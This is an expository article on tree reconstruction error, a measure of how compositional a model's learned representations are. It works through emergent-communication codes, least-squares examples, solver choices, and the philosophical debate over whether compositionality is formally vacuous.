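# Tree reconstruction error: measuring compositionality in learned representations

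## What it means for a representation to be compositional

Tree reconstruction error (TRE) measures how compositional a machine-learning model's learned representations are. Jacob Andreas proposed it in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (2019) for cases where we already know how the model's inputs break down into parts, such as a blue square into "blue" and "square", and want to know to what extent its representations of those inputs break down the same way.

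The idea behind it is older and comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) takes as its reference point the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Someone who knows the words "book", "thieves" and "steal", and the English rules for joining them, understands "book thieves steal" on first hearing. The principle can also apply to road signs. A no-left-turn sign puts a red circle and diagonal bar over a bent arrow, and the same circle and bar over a truck means that trucks are prohibited. We can ask whether road signs, or the codes inside a neural network, are compositional once we have settled what counts as a part of them.

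### A game with coloured shapes

Researchers have asked this question most often about communication games between neural networks. These games descend from a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, which, according to Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, shaped much of the later computer-science work. Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describes the common version. One network, the speaker, receives an object and emits a short string of symbols. A second network, the listener, receives the string and several candidate objects, and must pick the right one. Training rewards both networks when the pick is correct. The strings have no meaning at the start, so any convention the networks end up with comes from training.

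Suppose the objects are four coloured shapes and every message has four letters. After training, the speaker might use this code:

| Object | Message |
|---|---|
| blue square | xxaa |
| blue triangle | xxbb |
| green square | yyaa |
| green triangle | yybb |

A *representation* is what a model produces for an input. Here it is a discrete code, a string of letters. In other models it is a vector, a list of numbers that a network computes for an image or a phrase. Andreas treats both as a representation $f(x)$ that a model $f$ produces from an input $x$.

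The *primitives* are the smallest parts in the description of an input: blue, green, square and triangle. A *derivation* is a tree that shows how primitives combine to form an input. For a blue square it is ⟨blue, square⟩. Brackets can nest, so a scene with two objects might have the derivation ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩. The *derivation oracle*, written $D$, is whatever assigns a derivation to each input. It can be a set of labels, a parser, or the evaluator's own judgement. In a game like this one, whoever generated the pictures knows the colour and shape in each, so the oracle takes no extra work.

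Derivations describe the objects, not the messages. The derivation ⟨blue, square⟩, for example, contains neither xx nor aa. We still have to find out whether the messages have parts and whether those parts correspond to colour and shape.

### The homomorphism condition

The logician Richard Montague gave the principle of compositionality its usual mathematical form in 1970. Expressions form one system, with rules for joining them; meanings form another, with rules of their own. A slogan from 1983, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) repeats, sums up the view: meaning is a homomorphism between the two. For every rule $F$ that joins expressions there has to be a rule $G$ that joins meanings, such that

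$$m(F(e_1, e_2)) = G(m(e_1), m(e_2))$$

where $m$ is the assignment of meanings. So if $F$ joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul", some $G$ yields the meaning of the sentence from the meanings of those two pieces and nothing else.

Andreas carries this over to learned representations, with a single way of joining things on each side. Derivations join by bracketing. Representations join by a *composition function*, written $*$, which turns the representations of two parts into a representation of the whole. The model is compositional if, whenever $x$ has the derivation $\langle D(x_a), D(x_b) \rangle$,

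$$f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b).$$

A *homomorphism* is a mapping that gives the same result whether we join two things and then map the whole, or map each one and then join the results. Here $*$ is concatenation, which means writing one string after the other. Joining blue and square gives a blue square, for which the speaker's message is xxaa. Concatenating xx for blue and aa for square also gives xxaa. The same holds for the other three objects, so the code in the table meets the condition.

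If we swap the messages for the two triangles, the blue triangle becomes yybb and the green one xxbb. The four objects still have distinct messages, so a listener that had learned the list would never make a mistake, and the code works as well for communication as the first. But no single string can stand for "blue" any more, because it would have to be xx in front of a square and yy in front of a triangle. The code therefore fails the condition when the composition function is concatenation.

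The condition also requires two inputs with the same derivation to have the same representation, because its right-hand side depends only on the parts. If the oracle records only colour and shape, a large blue square and a small one must share a message. Trained networks often violate this condition, at least for a while.

### Two difficulties outside language

Applying Montague's condition to a fragment of English is laborious but clear enough. The linguist writes a lexicon that pairs each word with a meaning, adds rules for combining the meanings, and shows that the results are correct. Andreas identifies two problems with applying the same condition to a learned code.

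The first difficulty is that a speaker network does not come with a lexicon, such as a list that pairs xx with "blue". In the game, every object has both a colour and a shape, so the speaker never receives blue alone, and the $f(x_a)$ in the equation need not correspond to anything the model has ever produced. Andreas therefore uses a weaker requirement and treats the lexicon as an unknown to solve for. The code counts as compositional if *some* assignment of representations to primitives reproduces every message when composed according to the derivations.

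The second difficulty is that real codes follow rules only roughly. A good specimen comes from Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input*, who trained two networks on pictures of objects in eight colours and five shapes, 40 kinds in all, with 100 pictures of each kind. (Their listener saw a single picture and judged whether it showed the same kind of object as the speaker's.) Messages could run to 20 letters from an alphabet of five. Partway through training the networks were already right 93% of the time, and yet they used between 40 and 80 different messages for a single kind of object, which breaks the same-derivation rule about as badly as one could wish. Later, at 98% accuracy, the two networks had settled on a largely shared code. Here is a piece of it:

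| | Box | Cylinder | Capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | aaaac, aaaae | aaac, aaae | ac, ae |
| Yellow | aaaaaa | aaaaa | aaa |
| White | bbbbbb | bbbbb, bbbbd | bbbb, bbbd |
| Gray | aaa | aa | c |

The top two rows look like a small language. Messages for red objects end in c or e, those for yellow objects end in aa, and the letters before the ending depend on the shape: aaaa for a box, aaa for a cylinder, a for a capsule. The pattern then becomes less regular. Messages for white objects begin with b's, so "box" needs a second string, bbbbb, for some colours. Gray fits only if a colour ending can also delete letters from the shape string before it, and even then the gray capsule is irregular. The string aaa stands for both a gray box and a yellow capsule. The message for a cyan box is twenty a's.

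This code is not a homomorphism under concatenation, but it would be odd to call it arbitrary. Choi and colleagues concluded that compositionality is a matter of degree. They said they knew of no reliable way to quantify it for an arbitrary language, and asked for one.

The four-object game shows what a graded answer could look like. Suppose the speaker's message for the green triangle is yybx where the tidy code has yybb. If we keep xx, yy, aa and bb as the strings for the four primitives, concatenating them gets fifteen of the sixteen letters right. For the code with the swapped triangles, the best assignment of strings gets only twelve right. This ranking agrees with intuition, because the first code has a single slip, while in the second the strings for the colours change with the shape. TRE generalizes this exercise. It searches for the primitive representations that, when composed,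 come closest to reproducing the model's own, and the score is the average remaining distance.

### What researchers did before 2019

Researchers mostly judged compositionality by inspection. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, trained agents to direct one another around a simulated plane with coloured landmarks. They then watched which symbol went with which behaviour and attached English labels by hand, so that one exchange reads GOTO, GREEN. They note that this was feasible because the symbols were discrete and few (the vocabulary was capped at 20). Choi and colleagues' analysis is similar and shows the method's weakness, because the analysts devised the deletion rule for gray themselves. A stricter analyst might have listed the gray objects as exceptions and reported a less regular language from the same messages. Andreas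 objects that such inspection is slow and that other researchers cannot reproduce it. It is also unclear how one would read a table of 100-dimensional vectors this way.

Other tests relied on some feature of a particular task, such as the ability to elicit pairs of representations with a known relationship. These tests can give good evidence where they apply, but a score from one task is weak evidence about a model trained on another.

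In a third approach, Brighton and Kirby (2006), in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, modelled meanings and signals as points in two planes, and considered a language more compositional the more reliably neighbouring meanings had neighbouring signals. This already makes compositionality a matter of degree, and the method can be applied in other settings by correlating the distances between inputs with the distances between their codes. Andreas counts such a correlation as only weak evidence of compositionality. It depends only on distances between whole inputs and between whole codes, so a high value is consistent with there being a string for "blue" but does not identify that string or establish that one exists.

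The other stand-in was success on new combinations, and here it is easy to run separate things together.

### Structure in the inputs, in the code and in the behaviour

Whether the inputs have structure depends on the objects and on how someone has chosen to describe them. Andreas assumes that they do and uses a derivation oracle to supply the structure. TRE addresses whether the representations mirror that structure. *Compositional generalization* concerns the model's behaviour, specifically whether it handles unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts correctly.

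Agents can develop a code that isn't compositional even when the inputs are, as Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) showed in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their 64 objects varied in colour, shape and style, with four values for each. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by asking questions over two rounds. The inputs had the same structure in every version of the game, and the agents always reached 100% on the training objects. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent more or less ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. With 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, the agents reused symbols, but the meaning of an answer depended on the round and the task. A given answer to "what colour?" kept one meaning throughout only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answers to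 4 symbols and wiped the answering agent's memory between rounds.

On objects held out of training, the agents got both attributes right 25.6% of the time with the codebook, 38.5% with the shifting code and 74.4% with the consistent one. So structure in the inputs, even together with perfect performance in training, does not guarantee structure in the code. The figures also suggest that a compositional code helps with new combinations, but the three versions differed in vocabulary and memory as well, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Even the consistent code, which had a settled symbol for every attribute value, failed on about a quarter of the new objects, mostly because the answering agent received a correct question but chose the symbol for the wrong value, such as the wrong colour.

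Behavioural tests also need careful interpretation. Choi and colleagues held back five kinds of object and reported accuracies between 0.90 and 0.97 when either the speaker or the listener received one of them. But they paired each held-back object with all 40 kinds, so a listener that always answered "different" would have scored 39 out of 40, or 0.975. The informative trials are those in which both networks received the same held-back object, so the right answer was "same". Accuracy on these trials ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, with ten trials per object.

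A compositional code can also fail to generalize. If the speaker sends aaaa for every object, we can assign aa to every colour and aa to every shape, and concatenation reproduces each message exactly. The code therefore passes the test for compositionality, but the listener can only guess which object is meant, whether the object is old or new. This is a good reason not to measure compositionality by success on new combinations. Another is that Andreas wanted to test a claim then common in the field, that agents need compositional codes to generalize, and nobody can test that claim with a measure based on it.

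## How tree reconstruction error is defined and computed

A reader can find the best strings for blue, green, square and triangle by inspection when the code has only four short messages. Andreas turns this search into a minimisation problem so that a computer can solve it for larger codes and for vectors, where inspection doesn't work.

### The procedure

We start with a dataset $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. For each input $x_j$, the model produces a representation $f(x_j)$ and the oracle assigns a derivation $D(x_j)$. The evaluator then chooses a distance $\delta$ between representations and a composition function $*$.

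Andreas requires only that the distance is never negative and equals zero exactly when the two representations are identical. Squared Euclidean distance meets both conditions, even though it violates the triangle inequality. Cosine distance, which Andreas uses in two experiments, strictly speaking fails the second condition, because it depends only on direction and so the distance between (1, 0) and (2, 0) is zero.

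Next, every primitive $i$ gets a free vector $\eta_i$ of the same kind as the model's representations. From these vectors we build a reconstruction of each input, working from the bottom of its derivation to the top:

$$\hat f_\eta(i) = \eta_i \ \text{ for a primitive } i, \qquad \hat f_\eta(\langle d, d' \rangle) = \hat f_\eta(d) * \hat f_\eta(d').$$

For a scene with the derivation ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩, we compose the vectors for green and square, compose those for blue and triangle, and then compose the two results. The vector for blue is the same in every derivation that contains blue. Sharing vectors this way makes the test demanding, because we could fit almost any set of representations if each occurrence had its own vector.

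We then look for the vectors that bring the reconstructions as close as possible to the model's own representations,

$$\eta^* = \arg\min_\eta \sum_j \delta\big(f(x_j),\, \hat f_\eta(D(x_j))\big),$$

and read off the error for a single input and the average for the dataset:

$$\mathrm{TRE}(x) = \delta\big(f(x),\, \hat f_{\eta^*}(D(x))\big), \qquad \mathrm{TRE}(\mathcal{X}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \mathrm{TRE}(x_j).$$

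A low value means the representations are close to compositional, given the chosen $\delta$ and $*$. If the composition function has its own parameters, such as the entries of a matrix, the minimisation includes them too. The evaluator has to restrict $*$, because an arbitrary composition function can bring the error to zero whenever no two inputs share a derivation.

The reconstruction $\hat f_\eta$ is itself a small model whose only input is the derivation. Andreas notes that one can view TRE as the training loss of such a model. Researchers in natural language processing had long fitted composition functions to produce good phrase vectors. TRE applies the same techniques to the outputs of another model and measures the remaining error. Because the fit and the score use the same items, TRE measures how well primitives can describe existing representations, rather than how well they predict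 representations left out of the fit.

### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose a model assigns these vectors to four objects:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |

These representations clearly have some structure. The first number is 2 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and the second is larger for circles than for squares. But changing a square to a circle adds 2 to the second number when the object is red and 4 when it is blue.

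Take additive composition, so that the reconstruction of a red square is $\eta_{\text{red}} + \eta_{\text{square}}$. Whatever vectors we choose, the reconstructions satisfy

$$\hat f(\text{red square}) - \hat f(\text{red circle}) - \hat f(\text{blue square}) + \hat f(\text{blue circle}) = 0,$$

because each primitive occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same combination of the model's own vectors is (2, 0) − (2, 2) − (0, 0) + (0, 4) = (0, 2). No choice of primitives can remove this remainder, so the four errors have to absorb it between them.

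How they divide it depends on the distance. With squared distance the problem is ordinary least squares. Let $F$ be a matrix with one row for each object's representation, $H$ a matrix with one row for each primitive's vector, and $M$ a matrix that records which primitives each object contains. With the objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, and columns for red, blue, square and circle,

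$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reconstructions are the rows of $MH$, and choosing $H$ to minimise $\lVert F - MH \rVert^2$ is a standard least-squares problem. At the minimum, $M^\top(F - MH) = 0$, which means that the errors of all the objects that contain a given primitive add up to zero.

In the example this settles everything. Let $e$ be the error for the red square, meaning the model's vector minus the reconstruction. The two red objects' errors cancel, so the red circle's error is $-e$. The two squares' errors cancel too, so the blue square's is also $-e$, and then the blue circle's must be $e$. Putting these into the combination above gives $4e = (0, 2)$, so $e = (0, 0.5)$ and the fit misses every object by 0.5:

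| Object | Model's vector | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 0) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Red circle | (2, 2) | (2, 2.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue square | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Blue circle | (0, 4) | (0, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |

If $\delta$ is squared distance, TRE for this dataset is 0.25, the mean of the squared errors. The average unsquared error is 0.5.

The matrix form also works for objects with more attributes. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019), a study of models that must recognise kinds of object absent from their training data, uses visual attributes as primitives, and a table of which attributes apply to each item is an $M$ of this kind. If a scene contains two blue objects, its entry for blue is 2. Under addition, the shape of the tree has no effect, because ⟨⟨a, b⟩, c⟩ and ⟨a, ⟨b, c⟩⟩ give the same row.

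Datasets often contain many inputs with the same derivation, such as the 100 pictures of each kind of object in Choi and colleagues' game. These inputs all get the same reconstruction, so any spread among their representations adds to the error. Suppose each of our four objects appears in two pictures, and the second number in the representation is 1 above the value in the table for one picture and 1 below it for the other. The averages for the four objects and their reconstructions stay the same, but the mean squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.25. A model can have a high TRE because it represents pictures of the same kind of object differently, even if the averages for each kind are perfectly compositional.

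### The primitives are not unique

One solution for the example is red = (2, −0.5), blue = (0, 0.5), square = (0, 0) and circle = (0, 3). Adding (5, 5) to both colours and subtracting it from both shapes gives another solution, with red = (7, 4.5), blue = (5, 5.5), square = (−5, −5) and circle = (−5, −2). Every sum of a colour and a shape is unchanged, so the error is the same, and the data give no basis for choosing between the two solutions.

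The fitted primitives in this example can't be reliably read as the model's concepts, because the cosine similarity between red and blue is −0.24 in the first solution and 0.97 in the second. Only differences within an attribute are fixed. Red minus blue is (2, −1) in both solutions, and circle minus square is (0, 3). With $k$ attributes, $k - 1$ independent constant vectors can be shifted between attributes without changing the sums. Linear composition, $A\theta + B\theta'$ with learned matrices, adds further freedom. For derivations with just two primitives, we can multiply every fitted vector by the same invertible matrix and undo the change inside $A$ and $B$.

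### Dividing the error among items

With squared distance the reconstructions are unique even though the primitives are not, so each item has a definite error. Unsquared distance doesn't guarantee this. The four errors in the example still have to combine to (0, 2), so by the triangle inequality their lengths add up to at least 2, and the mean can't fall below 0.5. But many different fits reach that minimum:

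| Red | Blue | Square | Circle | Items with an error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | all four, 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | blue circle, 2 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | blue square, 2 | 0.5 |

TRE for the dataset is 0.5 in every case. For the blue circle alone, it can be anything from 0 to 2, depending on where the solver started and stopped.

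This matters when someone reads TRE item by item, because the scores depend on how the error is divided among the items. Andreas ranks two-word phrases by TRE(x) to see which ones the model represents as the sum of their word vectors. "Polo shirt" comes out among the most compositional and "nest egg" among the least.

In the two-by-two table, squared distance also fails to identify the odd item, because it always gives all four items errors of equal length. It works better in larger tables. Suppose the vectors for five colours and five shapes are perfectly additive, and one item's vector is then shifted by a distance $t$. The least-squares fit leaves an error of $0.64t$ on the shifted item, $0.16t$ on each of the eight items that share its colour or shape, and $0.04t$ on each of the other sixteen. Minimising unsquared distance instead puts the whole error $t$ on the shifted item, and this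 is the only solution when a single item is out of place in a complete table with at least three values of each attribute. The item scores therefore become trustworthy once each primitive occurs in enough combinations that an exception has little effect on the fit.

### Free vectors against data

The two-by-two example has four primitive vectors for four representations, but the fit isn't perfect because the movable constant reduces the model's freedom to three vectors' worth. That leaves one vector's worth of data to test the model, which is the remainder (0, 2).

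Taking $n$ values for each of $k$ attributes gives $n^k$ combinations but only $kn$ primitives, of which $kn - k + 1$ are effective. Perkins (2021) uses the same counts in *TEXREL* to argue that a network with many objects to name should need less memory to store words for parts than words for wholes. With ten values per attribute, two attributes give 100 combinations and 20 parts, while four give 10,000 combinations and 40 parts. For a single attribute, there are as many primitives as combinations, so TRE is always zero if each value occurs once.

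A low error is weaker evidence of compositionality when the ratio of effective vectors to combinations is high. If the representations are pure noise, made of independent numbers with mean zero and equal variance, an additive least-squares fit still accounts for three quarters of their expected squared length in a two-by-two table. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, used 25 colours and 25 shapes, which gives 625 combinations and 49 effective vectors. The same fit to noise would account for only about 8% in that case.

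All these counts assume that every combination is present. If we drop the blue square from the example, the other three objects fit exactly, whatever their vectors are. The same happens to any item with a primitive that occurs nowhere else. If "polo" appeared only in "polo shirt", its free vector could make up any difference between the phrase's vector and the vector for "shirt", and the phrase would have zero error. Andreas's derivations can avoid this because single words have derivations too. If the dataset also includes the word vector for "polo", the fitted vector has to match it as well.

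### Solving for vectors

Additive least squares has a closed-form solution, but most other choices of $\delta$ and $*$ do not. For those, Andreas uses gradient descent. The solver starts from initial vectors and computes the reconstructions. It then works out how a small change to each vector would affect the total error, moves every vector a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process. This works when the representations are continuous and both $\delta$ and $*$ are differentiable.

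In the two-by-two example, with squared distance and all four vectors starting at zero, the total squared error is 28. The update for red is proportional to the sum of the errors of the two red objects, (2, 0) + (2, 2) = (4, 2). A step size of 0.1 moves red to (0.8, 0.4), blue to (0, 0.8), square to (0.4, 0) and circle to (0.4, 1.2), and the total error falls to 6.56. Further steps bring it down towards the minimum of 1. The vectors settle at red = (1.5, 0.25), blue = (−0.5, 1.25), square = (0.5, −0.75) and circle = (0.5, 2.25), another of the equivalent solutions. The colour vectors together always receive the same total update as the shape vectors, so plain gradient descent never changes the movable constant, and its value depends only on the initialisation.

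This problem is convex, so gradient descent with a small enough step can't get stuck above the minimum. That guarantee disappears with cosine distance, or when the solver learns both the matrices and the primitives they multiply. The solver may then stop at a local minimum, and the error it returns is an upper bound on the true TRE. A poor optimiser makes a model look less compositional than it is, so running the fit from several starting points and keeping the lowest error is a simple precaution.

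The code Andreas released with the paper includes a solver of this kind. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which typically estimates the gradient at each step from part of the data.

### Solving for strings

We can't take a gradient with respect to a string, because we can't change a letter by a small amount. Andreas therefore handles the messages in communication games with a *continuous relaxation*, which replaces a discrete problem with a continuous one that contains it.

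In the game that Andreas studied, a message has four positions and the alphabet has sixteen symbols. Each message becomes a table of four rows and sixteen columns, with a 1 in each row to mark the symbol at that position and zeros elsewhere. The distance is $\ell_1$, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, so one wrong symbol adds 2 (a 1 that should be 0, and a 0 that should be 1). The composition function is linear, $A\theta + B\theta'$, where $A$ and $B$ can move symbols to other positions but can't turn one symbol into another. Andreas needs this function because each input is a pair of objects, and simple addition can't distinguish a green square with a blue triangle from a green triangle with a blue square.

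The relaxation lets the table for a primitive contain any numbers, such as 0.5 for x and 0.5 for y in the same position, but leaves the model's messages unchanged. The $\ell_1$ distance has a kink wherever an entry matches exactly, so the solver uses a subgradient there, which is any slope between those on the two sides. Otherwise the procedure is the same as for vectors.

When the messages for the two triangles are swapped in the earlier four-object code, setting blue to xx and green to yy gives each triangle two wrong letters and an error of 4. Each square has an error of 0, so TRE is 2. The relaxed problem has another solution, in which blue and green are both half x and half y in each of the first two positions. Every message then has an error of 2, so TRE is again 2. The relaxation doesn't lower the score here, but it can return "primitives" that are not strings and are identical for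 blue and green. In other codes it may lower the score, but it can never raise the true minimum, because every string is still among the allowed tables.

Korbak and colleagues built a separate solver for discrete codes and describe it in enough detail to repeat. They treat a message as one long vector whose length is the size of the alphabet times the length of the message. Their $A$ and $B$ are full matrices acting on this vector, so unlike Andreas's they can also change which symbol appears. In place of the $\ell_1$ distance they sum a cross-entropy error over the positions. This treats the numbers at each position as scores for the possible symbols, converts them to probabilities, and penalises a low probability for the symbol that the model actually used. They start from normally distributed random vectors and run 1,000 passes of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning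 rate of 0.1 and a small penalty (coefficient $10^{-5}$) on large parameters. (Their printed formula has "arg max" where it needs "arg min", which is worth knowing before copying it.)

Their results barely varied over five random seeds and held up when they changed the learning rate, the penalty and the number of passes, which suggests the optimisation is reliable. But their numbers are in different units from Andreas's. Cross-entropy also reaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, which the penalty discourages, so even a perfectly compositional code gets a small positive error from this solver.

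### When the error is exactly zero

TRE is meant to be a graded version of the homomorphism condition, so it should be zero exactly when that condition holds. Andreas states in Remark 1 that TRE(x) = 0 for every $x$ in the dataset if and only if $f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$ whenever $D(x) = \langle D(x_a), D(x_b) \rangle$.

To prove that zero error implies the condition, suppose TRE(x) = 0 for every $x$. Because $\delta$ is zero only for identical representations, $f(x) = \hat f(D(x))$ for every $x$ in the dataset. If $x$ has parts $x_a$ and $x_b$, its reconstruction is by definition the composition of their reconstructions. All three reconstructions equal the model's representations, so $f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b)$.

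For the converse, suppose the condition holds. Set each $\eta_i$ to the model's own representation of the input whose derivation is the primitive $i$. The reconstruction is then exact for primitives. If it is exact for $x_a$ and $x_b$, it is also exact for $x$, since $\hat f(D(x)) = f(x_a) * f(x_b) = f(x)$. By induction up the tree, the error is zero for every input.

This second argument assumes that the dataset contains an input for every part, and that inputs whose derivation is the same primitive share a representation. In *Modular Representations*, a set of teaching slides on the paper, Rami, Hope and Ekin make the related point that the exact condition assumes $f$ can produce representations for primitives. The argument fails on our two-by-two dataset, which contains no input that is just red or just square. The exact condition holds vacuously there because no object has its parts in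 the dataset, but the additive fit still misses by 0.5.

When some parts don't appear as inputs on their own, TRE is zero exactly when we can extend $f$ to those parts, giving each a single representation, so that the condition holds for all the derivations and their subtrees. The fitted primitives provide this extension. This is a weaker requirement than matching representations the model already has for the parts, and the dataset determines which requirement a score reflects. In Andreas's image-classification experiment, some concepts are single attributes and others combine two, so the model has its own vectors for some parts, and the fitted primitives must match them for TRE to be zero. In the communication game, every input is a pair of complete objects, so the solver can give "red" whatever value fits best.

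## Why an unrestricted composition function fits almost anything

The solver can choose any value for "red" with little harm as long as the composition function is fixed. If the solver can also choose any composition function, almost any set of representations gets an error of zero.

In the two-by-two example, addition missed every object by 0.5. Suppose we instead give red, blue, square and circle the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), which have nothing to do with the data, and define the composition function by listing its results:

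| Object | First part | Second part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Blue square | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

Every reconstruction is now exact. A list like this would also fit four random vectors or the code with the swapped triangles, which failed under concatenation. This zero error is a *trivial solution*. It comes from the freedom of the composition function, so we learn nothing from it about the representations.

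### Remark 2 and its missing premise

Andreas gives the general argument in Remark 2. Suppose the oracle assigns every input its own derivation, so that no two inputs share one. Then some composition function always achieves zero error. To build it, we go through every input $x$ with parts $x_a$ and $x_b$, define

$$f(x_a) * f(x_b) = f(x),$$

and use the model's own representations as the reconstructions. Andreas concludes that some advance commitment to a restricted composition function is essentially inevitable.

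The premise about derivations matters because even a lookup table has to give inputs with the same derivation the same reconstruction. In the version of the example with two pictures of each of the four objects, the mean squared error under addition was 1.25. A table lowers it only to 1, because it can match the average representation of each object but not the representations of all eight pictures.

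The construction also needs a representation for every part. If the model never receives red on its own, the solver can choose any vector for it, as we did with (1, 0), provided different parts get different vectors.

There is one more premise, which Andreas does not state. A composition function receives representations, not derivations, so it can't distinguish two parts that the model represents identically. Suppose the dataset contains four inputs with the derivations ⟨a, b⟩, ⟨c, d⟩, ⟨⟨a, b⟩, e⟩ and ⟨⟨c, d⟩, e⟩. All four derivations are different, as Remark 2 requires. Suppose also that the model represents the first two inputs by the same vector $u$ and the last two by different vectors $v$ and $w$. For zero error, the reconstructions of ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨c, d⟩ must both equal $u$, and so

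$$v = u * \eta_e = w,$$

which contradicts our assumption that $v$ and $w$ differ. No composition function can reach zero here, so Remark 2 is false as stated. It becomes true if we add that inputs which serve as parts of other inputs must all have different representations.

Numerals are a natural example. Suppose we split the first digit from the rest, so that 17 is ⟨1, 7⟩, 07 is ⟨0, 7⟩ and 107 is ⟨1, ⟨0, 7⟩⟩, and represent each numeral by its value. Both 7 and 07 have the value 7, so composing 1 with 7 would have to give both 17 and 107.

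This safeguard is weaker than it looks. If we let the reconstruction of 07 be 7.001, the table has separate entries for (1, 7) and (1, 7.001) and can map the first to 17 and the second to 107. The only remaining error is the 0.001 on 07. With squared distance and an arbitrary composition function, we can bring the error as close to zero as we like without reaching it. Discrete codes offer more protection, because the smallest change to a message is a whole letter.

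### Synonyms, and why vectors have none

The missing premise is related to a condition from formal semantics that replacing a part with a synonym must not change the meaning of the whole. The logician Wilfrid Hodges uses this condition in his formal work on compositionality. It depends only on which expressions are synonymous, not on what they mean. *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (Westerståhl, 1998) shows that the condition holds exactly when a suitable composition function exists, given the modest assumption that synonyms can occur in the same places. A meaning function is therefore compositional whenever no two expressions have the same meaning, because there are no synonyms to swap.

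Natural languages have synonyms, at least according to semantic theories, so the condition can fail. Westerståhl repeats an example from the semanticists Groenendijk and Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" and "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park" are true in exactly the same situations, so they are synonyms if meanings are truth conditions. But if the next sentence is "He whistles", "he" can refer to the man in the park only after the first sentence. Truth conditions alone therefore can't give a compositional account of meaning for sequences of sentences, and Groenendijk and Stokhof replaced them with a richer notion of meaning that can.

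Learned vectors rarely provide a comparable counterexample. A hidden layer may output hundreds of floating-point numbers, and two different inputs will hardly ever produce the same values for all of them, even if the network treats the inputs alike for every practical purpose. Collisions do occur in discrete codes, such as the string aaa for both a gray box and a yellow capsule in Choi and colleagues' game, and when a network gives the same output for every input. If no two inputs share a representation, the substitution condition holds automatically, so it is not a useful test.

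For vectors, a more useful requirement would be that nearly equal parts produce nearly equal wholes. Addition satisfies this requirement, since changing one part by 0.001 changes the sum by 0.001. The table for the numerals violates it badly, because the same change moves the result from 17 to 107.

### The dispute over whether compositionality is vacuous

Philosophers and linguists had already argued over a similar construction for languages. In 1994, Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that we can encode any assignment of meanings as a compositional one. Let $m(s)$ be the original meaning of an expression $s$. Its new meaning $\mu(s)$ is a list of pairs. One entry pairs $s$ itself with $m(s)$, which keeps the old meaning recoverable. The others pair the new meaning of each expression $t$ that can follow $s$ with the new meaning of the combination. To compose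 two expressions we look up the second in the list for the first, so that

$$\mu(s \cdot t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)).$$

For example, the list for "high" has an entry for "wall" that leads to the meaning of "high wall", and one for "seas" that leads to the idiomatic meaning of "high seas". This makes the idiom formally as compositional as the regular phrase. (If an expression can follow itself, its list may have to contain itself, so the proof uses a version of set theory that allows this.) Zadrozny compares the construction to defining a mathematical function case by case, and concludes that the usual definition of compositionality is formally vacuous.

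Kazmi and Pelletier replied in 1998 with two objections, which Lappin and Zadrozny try to answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The first is that $\mu$ replaces the meanings of the language with something else, so its compositionality doesn't show that the original semantics was compositional. Lappin and Zadrozny reply that semanticists have replaced simple meanings with functions at least since Montague, and that the old meanings can still be recovered. The second objection is that mapping every expression to itself is also compositional, and anyone who knows $m$ can recover the meanings from that mapping, but it is obviously not a theory of meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny answer that this mapping only returns the words, so the meanings have to come from $m$, whereas $\mu$ contains the meanings.

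Westerståhl makes a similar objection with an even simpler construction. If we let the new meaning of each expression be the pair ⟨expression, old meaning⟩, no two expressions share a meaning, so the new semantics is compositional and we can read the old meanings off the pairs. We learn nothing about compositionality from something this trivial, and Westerståhl argues that we learn no more from Zadrozny's theorem. If two synonyms behave differently in some context, the theorem lets us remove the problem by giving them different new meanings, but it doesn't explain why their meanings should differ. Dever joined the discussion a year later in *Compositionality as Methodology* (1999).

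Lappin and Zadrozny's defence depends on what counts as a synonym. They prove that a version of $\mu$ gives two expressions the same new meaning whenever we can swap them everywhere without changing the meaning of any whole. Expressions that seem synonymous but behave differently in some context must get different meanings in any compositional theory. They argue that insisting these expressions stay synonymous adds a requirement that the standard definition doesn't contain.

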